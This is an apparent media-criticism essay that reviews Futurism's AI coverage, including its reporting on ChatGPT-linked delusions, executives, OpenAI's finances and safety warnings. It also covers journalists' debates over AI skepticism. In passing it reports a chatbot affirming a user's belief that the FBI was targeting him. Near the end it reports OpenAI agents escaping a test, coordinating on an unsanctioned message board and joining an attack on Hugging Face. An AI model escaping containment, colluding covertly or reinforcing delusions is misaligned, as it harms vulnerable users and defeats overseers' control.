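Futurism did far more of its own reporting on people who developed delusions while using ChatGPT. Its coverage began with Tangermann's *ChatGPT Users Are Developing Bizarre Delusions*, which retold a Rolling Stone article about Reddit posts. Friends and relatives described people who believed that a sentient AI had chosen them for sacred missions. Tangermann wrote that the technology "may be driving countless of its users" into such delusions, though nobody had tried to count them.

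Harrison Dupré's June 2025 investigation, *People Are Becoming Obsessed with ChatGPT and Spiraling Into Severe Delusions*, had much better evidence. She interviewed relatives and friends, some of whom gave her screenshots of the conversations. In one, ChatGPT told a man the FBI was targeting him and assured him he wasn't crazy. She showed the material to Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist at Stanford University, who said the replies were making delusions worse. OpenAI responded that it had designed ChatGPT to be factual, neutral and safety-minded, and had built in safeguards against reinforcing harmful ideas.

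The screenshots are the strongest part of this evidence because they show what ChatGPT wrote, while a relative can misremember. They can't show whether the man would have become ill without ChatGPT. Vasan judged conversations. The families who contact a journalist are also likely to have seen the worst cases.

In a passage that the blog onfocus quoted, Harrison Dupré also described OpenAI executives' predictions about remaking the economy as "outsize claims" similar to the delusions she had heard about. The blogger suggested that when the media repeat such claims credulously, users come to think they are tapping into genius. This seems plausible, since people are more likely to believe a machine they have heard described as nearly superhuman. But testing this hypothesis would require knowing what these users believed about ChatGPT before they became ill.

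Later reporting supports her account. Michigan Public (2026) reported on a support group called the Human Line, which has around 200 members. One of its founders, Etienne Brisson, had a relative who became convinced that ChatGPT was sentient and was involuntarily hospitalised for three weeks. Other members described broken marriages, disappearances and deaths. The membership includes friends and family, so it isn't a count of cases.

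OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of people using ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, or about 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users. Many of them may already have been ill, and a rate for users alone can't distinguish people ChatGPT harmed from people who used it while unwell. The estimate still shows that Harrison Dupré had found something much larger than a few odd cases. Around that time, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, argued that the company still wasn't doing enough, and Futurism's story on his criticism was one of the 16 on its OpenAI page.

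The site has been quick to dismiss OpenAI's attempts to protect vulnerable users. In August 2026 Tangermann reviewed a new version of ChatGPT for younger people in *ChatGPT for Teens Is an Immediate, Dismal Failure* (2026). The summary is a forecast, based on "some early impressions", that the feature is "unlikely to meaningfully improve the situation". Early tests can show that a safeguard is easy to get around, but nobody could have known that soon whether the feature reduces harm among teenagers.

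### Executives, jobs and public anger

Futurism's writers put more of their own politics into stories about executives. In *AI Billionaires Are Starting to Get Scared*, which was illustrated with a guillotine, Wilkins (2026) argued that technology billionaires had stopped telling workers to expect mass unemployment and begun proposing ways to help them. Wilkins cited Jeff Bezos, the executive chairman of Amazon, who said that the lower-earning half of Americans should pay no federal income tax, and Elon Musk, who had suggested a "universal high income". Wilkins noted that Bezos had paid no federal income tax in 2007 or 2011.

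These facts are easy to check, and the comparison with Bezos's own taxes is relevant to a proposal about who should pay. But neither man's proposal shows that he is frightened. Bezos's remarks, as Wilkins quoted them, were about taxes, and a person might favor either policy out of conviction, calculation or both. Wilkins inferred fear from the timing, because the proposals came as protesters were fighting data centers and tearing down AI surveillance cameras. Four weeks later he wrote a follow-up with almost the same headline, *AI Zillionaires Are Starting to Get Scared* (2026). Its evidence is better, at least for the investor Mark Cuban, whom it names as worried that the backlash might become a revolution.

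Landymore (2026), in *Tech CEOs Have a Problem*, also presented one man's opinion as a trend. According to the headline, the executives' "closest allies" are turning against AI, but the summary mentions only Paul Graham, a cofounder of the startup investor Y Combinator. Graham, a prominent advocate of AI, said that he considered using it a sign of laziness and dishonesty. His remark is notable because it goes against his own interests, and Landymore could have reported it as Graham's view alone.

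The stories about employment outside journalism record what people fear and propose. Sanders wanted to break up OpenAI before it wiped out jobs, and Wilkins wrote about workers who need their wages to eat and see a doctor. Both may be right about the danger, but readers can't tell from a senator's proposal or a billionaire's change of tone how many jobs AI has eliminated. Measuring that would take employment data and a way to separate AI from the other reasons companies cut staff.

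### The warning about OpenAI's finances

One of Wilkins's October 2025 stories was headlined "Sam Altman Now Has the Power to 'Crash the Global Economy,' Financial Analyst Warns". The summary put OpenAI's "outstanding debts" at more than $1 trillion. That matches the widely reported total of OpenAI's deals for chips and data centers, which were mostly promises to buy computing over many years, not loans. The difference matters because a company can often renegotiate or delay a purchase, while a lender can demand repayment.

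A year later, the concern looked more justified than the wording. On November 5, 2026, the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record, The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. Later that month, the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system. It called the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", according to Reuters in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. Financing is circular when, for example, a chip company invests in an AI company that then buys its chips, so trouble at one quickly affects the other.

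The Bank was worried about the whole network of lenders, cloud companies and AI firms, and the danger doesn't depend on Altman alone. The crash has not happened. Even after another drop on December 4, the Nasdaq was slightly above its level when Wilkins wrote. The analyst had pointed to a real weakness but gave no date or probability, which makes the warning hard to prove wrong.

### Safety warnings as hype and as danger

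Futurism ridicules the AI industry's promises. When people in the industry say that AI could kill everyone, the site has treated their warnings both as promotion and as real danger, sometimes in the same article. Landymore (2026), in *Top AI Researchers Terrified of a "Chernobyl Moment"*, retold a Wired report on American and Chinese researchers who wanted their countries to cooperate on AI safety. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist at MIT, had told Wired that almost everyone in the field could agree that AI "doesn't need a Chernobyl moment".

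Landymore acknowledged that Casper hadn't elaborated, but inferred that researchers fear both a catastrophe and lasting damage to the public's view of AI, as happened with nuclear power. This is sensible, but the headline adds terror, "a mass casualty event, or worse" and a world that turns against AI "forever". Readers who see only the headline will think Casper predicted much more than he did.

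Landymore wrote that AI companies had helped stoke the alarm about cyberattacks. His example was Anthropic, which had announced its Claude Mythos model but withheld it from the public, "purportedly" because it could break into every major operating system and web browser. He also described how freely available models increase the same risk. A company can profit from advertising a real danger, and Anthropic's warning seems to have been more than a sales pitch. Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* that more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, and that the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI. Attackers still exploit only about 1.4% of them, but at that rate, the number of exploited flaws doubles when the total does.

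Futurism is generally more willing to believe warnings when they embarrass a company. In *Anthropic Was Meant to Be the More Responsible AI Lab*, Tangermann (2026) reported that a "terrified" researcher had resigned, warning that the company wasn't acting responsibly as AI spiraled out of control. Days later, in *Trump's Uninformed Blundering About the AI Slowdown Could Literally Threaten Humankind's Future* (2026), Tangermann attacked the president for wanting to press ahead to beat China. That headline makes sense only if advanced AI may be immensely dangerous. A researcher who gives up a well-paid job is probably sincere, but the forecast could still be wrong.

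The pattern has exceptions. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs*, took seriously the company's statement that it was slowing the development and release of models over concerns about security and alignment (getting a model to behave as people intend). Landymore (2026), in *Nobel-Winning Computer Scientist Says AI Has Become Conscious*, reported Geoffrey Hinton's views under a headline that included the words "We're Toast" but left out his condition. According to the summary, Hinton said humankind would be toast unless it got on AI's side now.

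The headline of Landymore (2026), *Sacked OpenAI Insiders Say the Company Is Firing Anyone Who Warns*, is broader than the complaint made by the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026. According to the article, they said the firings were scaring colleagues into silence about safety risks, which is a serious allegation but a narrower one than firing "anyone". The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that OpenAI accused the three of mishandling sensitive information and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute that. Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, the firings could have frightened other employees.

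Futurism's suspicion of companies misled it most in July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken out of a test and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wilkins (2026), in *Suspicion Grows About OpenAI's Tale About Its Rogue Hacker AI*, wrote that holes were beginning to form in the story. Doubt was reasonable while OpenAI was the main source for an event that also advertised how powerful its models were. But the break-in was real. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. According to the Los Angeles Times, California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

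## How journalists and industry figures received the coverage

Other outlets widely repeated Futurism's findings, and several writers praised its investigations. Hardly anyone seems to have published an opinion of the site's mocking tone. Journalists have argued at length about skeptical AI coverage, but the main participants don't mention Futurism, so their arguments apply to it only indirectly.

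### Outlets that repeated or built on the stories

TheWrap's *Plagiarism Runs Rampant on Many AI-Scribed CNET Articles* retold Christian's comparison of CNET's text with earlier articles. It credited Futurism, though not Christian by name, and asked CNET for comment. The headline presents the plagiarism as fact, but the line under it says the investigation "alleges" copying. TheWrap described no comparison of its own, so its article spread the finding without adding evidence for it.

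The Daily Beast covered the story in a one-paragraph item that left out some qualifications. It said CNET had published the articles without disclosing them, although CNET had a disclosure note behind the byline. It also mentioned "potential legal trouble", but Christian had accused CNET of plagiarism, which is an ethical offense, and Plagiarism Today thought such short, reworded passages were unlikely to support a copyright claim.

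In Windows Central's *CNET proves the point*, Sean Endicott quoted the sentence about earning $10,300, explained the mistake and mentioned an archived copy that still contained it. He also argued that software can fill in templates but most other news writing still needs a person. His headline called current AI "dumber than you", a claim far broader than a few bad finance explainers could support.

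The technology forum Slashdot shared one of Maggie Harrison Dupré's stories on ChatGPT and delusions in *People Are Being Committed After Spiraling Into 'ChatGPT Psychosis'*. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that advanced AI could kill everyone, cite Futurism in *AI-Induced Psychosis*, part of the online supplement to their book. They use the cases as evidence that developers can't reliably control what their models do. They list a Rolling Stone article from May 2025, several Futurism articles from June, and then coverage by Time, CBS, the Guardian and others. Futurism was clearly early, but the order of publication doesn't show that the later outlets got the story from it.

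Some outlets used the site's commentary too. Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading* (2024), a list of recommended media stories, included Frank Landymore's piece on a bad answer from Google's AI that people had traced to an 11-year-old Reddit joke. The AI critics Emily Bender and Alex Hanna discussed a short article by Noor Al-Sibai on their podcast, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000. Mind Matters quoted Harrison Dupré's verdict that AI "can still be very, very stupid". Bender and Hanna already shared Futurism's doubts, so their interest is weak evidence of how others received the commentary.

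### Judgments of the reporting

The clearest praise for Christian is in Techdirt's *CNET Insiders Say Tech Outlet Softened Coverage To Please Advertisers*, which calls his coverage of CNET "essential reading". The article doesn't discuss Futurism's tone or other work. It overstates the findings, saying that more than half of the 77 articles had "significant errors", when CNET described most of the corrections as minor.

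Plagiarism Today agreed that CNET's passages were "absolutely plagiarism" but considered them "pretty bad, but not the worst". It said students often paraphrase this poorly, usually because of weak writing habits and without meaning to deceive. Jeff Schatten, one of the professors Christian consulted, took a harsher view. Plagiarism Today thought the poor disclosure reflected worse on CNET than the copying did, because people, not software, had made that decision.

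Michael Halassa, a psychiatrist and neuroscientist, came closest to criticizing Futurism directly. In *AI Psychosis?*, he called the investigative reporting "extraordinary", citing the New York Times and Futurism, but objected to headlines about chatbots "causing" psychosis or "preying" on vulnerable people. He suggested that a chatbot amplifies what a person already believes, as a private journal or an online forum can, but more powerfully because it develops the ideas and responds. He also worried that alarming coverage might lead some people to see themselves as victims of AI when their distress had other causes.

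Halassa didn't say whose headlines he meant. He cited two Futurism stories, and Futurism did assert a cause in one of their headlines, which included the phrase "ChatGPT-Driven Psychosis." John Gruber, who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, made a similar complaint about a New York Times story. He accepted that ChatGPT had fed a man's delusions but saw "zero evidence" that it had caused them (Gruber, 2025).

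Their objection is a fair criticism of the headlines, but it weakens the reporting less than it might seem. A chatbot that makes a delusion worse until someone needs hospital treatment has contributed to the harm, even if something else started the illness. Halassa also acknowledged that some of the people had no apparent history of mental illness, and his explanation fits those cases less well.

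Van Zandt (2019) published the only general rating of the site, in *Daily Source Bias Check*. He rated the site's factual reporting "high", found no failed fact checks and described its loaded language as "minimal to moderate". He last updated the review in September 2019, before the critical AI coverage began, so it doesn't cover the headlines of 2026.

It appears that no AI executive has publicly criticized Futurism or Christian by name, and that no journalist or researcher has published a sustained complaint that the site is one-sided. Engadget's objection to the word "plagiarism" is about the closest another newsroom came to such a complaint. Companies that answered Futurism's questions defended their products but did not criticize its tone. Their silence does not show that they approved, because a large company has little to gain from arguing publicly with a small site, and private complaints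 to editors leave no public record.

### Casey Newton and his critics

The best-known argument over AI skepticism began in December 2024 with Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*. Casey Newton, who runs the newsletter, divided critics into those who believe AI "is fake and sucks" and those, including himself, who believe it is "real and dangerous". To show that the technology was real, he cited ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users, the industry's planned spending and uses such as software that detects tuberculosis from a patient's voice.

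Newton's main target was Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had published problems that GPT-2 and GPT-3 got wrong but GPT-4 later got right. Newton thought people who focused on such failures took false comfort in the idea that AI would soon disappear, and so would be unprepared for the harm it could do. Marcus told him that companies often train their models on the exact examples Marcus publishes, which fixes the errors but not the weakness behind them. Marcus replied at greater length in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, where he accepted that some of the essay was "dead-on" but called it among the most poorly considered that Newton had written.

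Others rejected the two camps. Benjamin Riley, who writes about education, counted at least nine kinds of skeptic (Willison, 2024, *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*). Paris Marx, a technology critic, replied in Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has "real and dangerous" consequences* that AI can both work badly and be dangerous. A system that gives wrong answers does more damage when people trust it.

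Marx complained more broadly that technology reporters are too close to the companies they cover. They had repeated Uber's account of gig work while drivers lost protections, and Newton himself had come to regret keeping "an open mind" about cryptocurrency. Marx expected the same credulity to help AI companies and therefore thought skeptics were essential.

Neither Newton nor Marx mentions Futurism. It doesn't fit either of Newton's camps, because its writers ridicule AI products but also report the harm those products do. Newton has turned out to be right about capability, and Futurism's reference to "purported" breakthroughs in mathematics is the sort of mistake he warned about. Harrison Dupré's work on delusions supports Marx, because she found a serious problem by listening to families instead of companies.

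Newton's charge of false comfort fits some other skeptics better. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Luu examined the forecasts of Ed Zitron, a public relations executive and prominent critic of the AI industry. Luu found that Zitron relied on minor problems to argue that large technology companies were dying, though those problems could not have caused a collapse.

### Industry sources and journalists' distrust

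Researchers have tested whether the press repeats what the industry says, with mixed results. In 2024, Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, reviewed the evidence in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. He cited a 2018 study of British coverage in which nearly 60% of articles concerned industry products, initiatives or announcements, and a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. A later review of 30 studies found mostly positive coverage. Nielsen concluded that reporters often take claims about AI at face value and so feed the hype, though he noted that many technologists complain of relentlessly negative coverage.

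Most of those studies predate ChatGPT, and newer research is more favorable to journalists. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil between 2020 and 2023, which found more critical reporting than people had assumed. Vicsek and colleagues (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, found that three leading American dailies were generally cautious about AI, but that their tone was more positive when only developers or vendors discussed their own tools. That difference supports Nielsen's view of how industry sources affect a story, though the papers' general caution weakens his verdict on the press as a whole.

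Nielsen's point applies to Futurism's aggregated stories, although he doesn't mention Futurism and the newer studies examined daily newspapers. A Futurism writer can change the tone of another outlet's article, but without new reporting the story depends on the sources the first reporter chose.

In the Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2025), Max Read, a journalist who writes the newsletter Read Max, explained why many of his colleagues distrust AI companies. People in the technology industry openly tell journalists that AI will put them out of work and that this is good for the world. Journalists also remember the venture capital that poured into digital media and the "pivot to video", when publishers rearranged their work to suit Facebook. Read thinks both made the business worse.

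Vox Media, which owns New York magazine, had licensed its articles to OpenAI, and Read asked it to leave out a piece he had written. Vox Media's lawyers told him that he couldn't opt out or learn how OpenAI would use his work. He estimated that the article was worth between $5 and $50 to the company.

Read wasn't discussing Futurism, but his explanation fits a newsroom whose best-known investigation exposed the automation of writers' work. Christian and his colleagues have a personal stake in the subject, which may explain why they look for such stories. CNET's description of compound interest was wrong regardless of that stake, but the stake is a reason for caution when they make predictions that readers can't check, especially about jobs.

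In *the ai backlash backlash*, Read also described his annoyance at "smug wholesale dismissiveness" toward AI and wrote that generative AI's output had become much more reliable since 2022. He asked journalists to stop using the term "artificial general intelligence", usually meaning AI that can do almost any mental task a person can. He argued that there is no agreed test for it and that using the term casually helps companies raise money.

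### Mocking what a chief executive said

In March 2026 the freelance reporter Karl Bode attacked articles that simply relay an executive's claim. *"CEO Said A Thing!" Journalism* gives four satirical rules for writing one. The reporter must never challenge the claim, mention the executive's earlier false promises, quote an independent expert or return later to check whether the claim came true. Bode considered Business Insider, Fortune and Forbes the worst offenders and didn't mention Futurism.

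Futurism's mocking stories break the first rule, since a writer who reports that Sam Altman "crows" about AI has plainly challenged him. But mockery alone doesn't give readers historical context, expert comment or follow-up reporting. Joe Wilkins's article on Jeff Bezos's tax proposal did better because it included some of Bezos's tax history. In the Tech Won't Save Us episode *The Problem with "CEO Said a Thing" Journalism w/ Karl Bode*, Bode told Marx that reporters could easily call an academic who has studied the subject for decades and add a paragraph.

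A hostile story can also spread the claim it attacks. Zitron may be a poor forecaster, but he reasonably argued that no amount of later journalism can make up for the automatic coverage of everything Elon Musk promises (quoted in Roush, 2024, *Let's stop covering everything about Zuckerberg, Altman and Musk*). Sam Harnett, a former technology reporter, saw a similar problem in first-person reviews of gig-work apps. In *How Tech Journalists Are Fueling the AI Hype Machine*, Loewinger quotes him as saying that even critical reviews gave the companies "a lot of free advertising" by presenting their services as totally new.

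Readers who see only Futurism's headline about Altman's boast learn what he said and that the site thinks little of it, but not whether he is right. Futurism still has a reason to keep publishing such stories, because it makes most of its money from advertising and, according to *Technological Hype and AI in Journalism* (2025), news outlets can gain attention by resisting hype as well as by adopting it. Nobody seems to have measured whether Futurism's readers come away believing the executives less.

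Testing a claim takes more work than mocking it, but it gives readers something they can use. Julia Angwin, the founder of the news site Proof News, told Loewinger about Devin, which its maker presented as an AI software engineer. Journalists had written about it based on demonstration videos. Carl Brown, a software developer, repeated a task from one of the videos in 36 minutes and saw from the timestamps that Devin had taken more than six hours. Christian did the same kind of checking when he tested Connie Guglielmo's assurances about CNET's AI articles against one she had recommended.
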